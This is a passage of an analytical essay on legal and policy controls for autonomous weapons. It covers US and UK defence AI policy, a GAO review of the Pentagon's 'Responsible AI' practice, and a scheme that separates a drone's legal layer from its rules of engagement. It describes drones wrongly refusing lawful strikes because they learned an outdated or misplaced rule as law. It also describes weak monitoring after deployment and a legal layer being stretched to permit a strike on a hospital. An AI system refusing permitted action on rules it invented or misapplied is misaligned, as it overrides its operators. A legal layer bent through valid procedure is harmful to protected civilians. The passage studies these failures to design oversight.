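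Congress could turn some of this policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate bill with detailed provisions on autonomous weapons and a House version that mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon. If a testing requirement became a statute, the secretary could no longer drop it by signing a new directive. Anyone maintaining a labelled rule file would have to change the requirement's listed source and the list of who can waive it, even if its wording stayed the same.

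### What British policy requires

In its 2022 policy, the UK defence ministry promises that its use of AI will always comply with applicable British and international law. The policy's five principles cover human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the reduction of bias and harm. They are goals for a whole programme and are too general to settle who may edit a drone's legal rules.

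A later British directive, JSP 936, shows what could go wrong if a developer treated those goals as law. Liivoja quotes its requirement that staff identify everyone an AI system affects, including the targets of military action, and assess the effects on each group. The effects must be as positive as possible, and the benefits must outweigh any harm. This makes sense as an exercise during development, when it could prompt staff to ask, for example, whether operators will lose skills by relying on the system.

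Proportionality, however, doesn't count harm to enemy fighters. If a programmer copied the British requirement into the legal layer, a drone might refuse a lawful strike because of the harm to the mortar crew. The requirement belongs in the development file, along with its source and purpose.

### The watchdog's findings

Written policy also needs people to apply it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 14 October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, examined how the Pentagon applies its "Responsible AI" guidelines. These grew from five ethical principles in 2020 to six tenets in 2021 and 64 lines of work in 2022. By February 2026 the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI.

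NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials, each working on a different weapon or tool. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

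Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. GAO also didn't ask whether any system mixed law with rules of engagement. But the answers about monitoring are directly relevant, because a system that has learned an old rule as law behaves normally until the rules loosen, which may be years after its last test. If nobody is monitoring the system by then, its wrong refusals may look like ordinary faults.

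The office that helps teams apply the guidelines had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but had filled only three posts by February 2026. GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest, and recommended that it address the staffing problem and define roles in its Responsible AI forum. The Pentagon agreed, but NPR found that it had done neither by 22 October. Keeping two layers of rules apart would add to the work of applying the guidelines, since someone has to label each rule, maintain the table of authority and read the test results.

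Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." They are not law, rules of engagement or even a formal department instruction, so a developer who built them into a weapon would need a separate label for them.

The label "Responsible AI" would need a date too. According to GAO, the January 2026 strategy included under that label its demand for models without suppliers' usage limits. A developer who followed the guidelines in 2023 might have seen a supplier's extra restrictions as responsible, but by 2026 Responsible AI could require removing them. A model trained on undated documents from both years would have no sound way to tell which meaning was current.

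### Whose law is in the legal layer

All these controls protect the legal layer from careless or unauthorised changes. They don't make its contents correct. The software never holds L itself, only somebody's interpretation of it. If M is that interpretation, what the system actually allows is:

M ∩ R(t)

Suppose a second lawyer reviews the ten strikes and thinks strike 6 would cause excessive harm. M then consists of strikes 1 to 5 and 7, and under the new rules the system allows five strikes instead of six. The test with rules that permit everything can't settle which lawyer is right, because its expected answers also come from lawyers. Allies have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since a British and an American legal layer would differ wherever the two countries have joined different treaties.

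A government can also use the legal layer to do what it could not do through the rules of engagement. A hospital can lose its protection, normally after a warning, if fighters use it to commit acts harmful to the enemy. A government lawyer under pressure might stretch this exception to cover any hospital that treats enemy fighters. If a legal officer and the developer then updated M through the proper procedure, the drone would allow strike 8, even though the signatures were valid, the labels were accurate and the stores were still separate.

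Designers can't rule this out without making the legal layer impossible to correct, and it sometimes needs correcting. In 2023, for example, the US manual adopted a presumption that people are civilians. Any system built on the earlier text should then have changed its answers, but one with a legal layer that no one could edit would have kept the weaker protection.

Developers can make a change in legal interpretation hard to hide. Before it takes effect, they can test the old and new versions of the system under rules of engagement that permit everything, and list every strike on which the answers differ. Lawyers who did not write the new opinion, and who don't report to the commander who wants it, should see that list and be able to delay the update. In this case the list would have one entry, a strike on a field hospital, which they could review even if they don't have time to study forty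 pages of legal reasoning.
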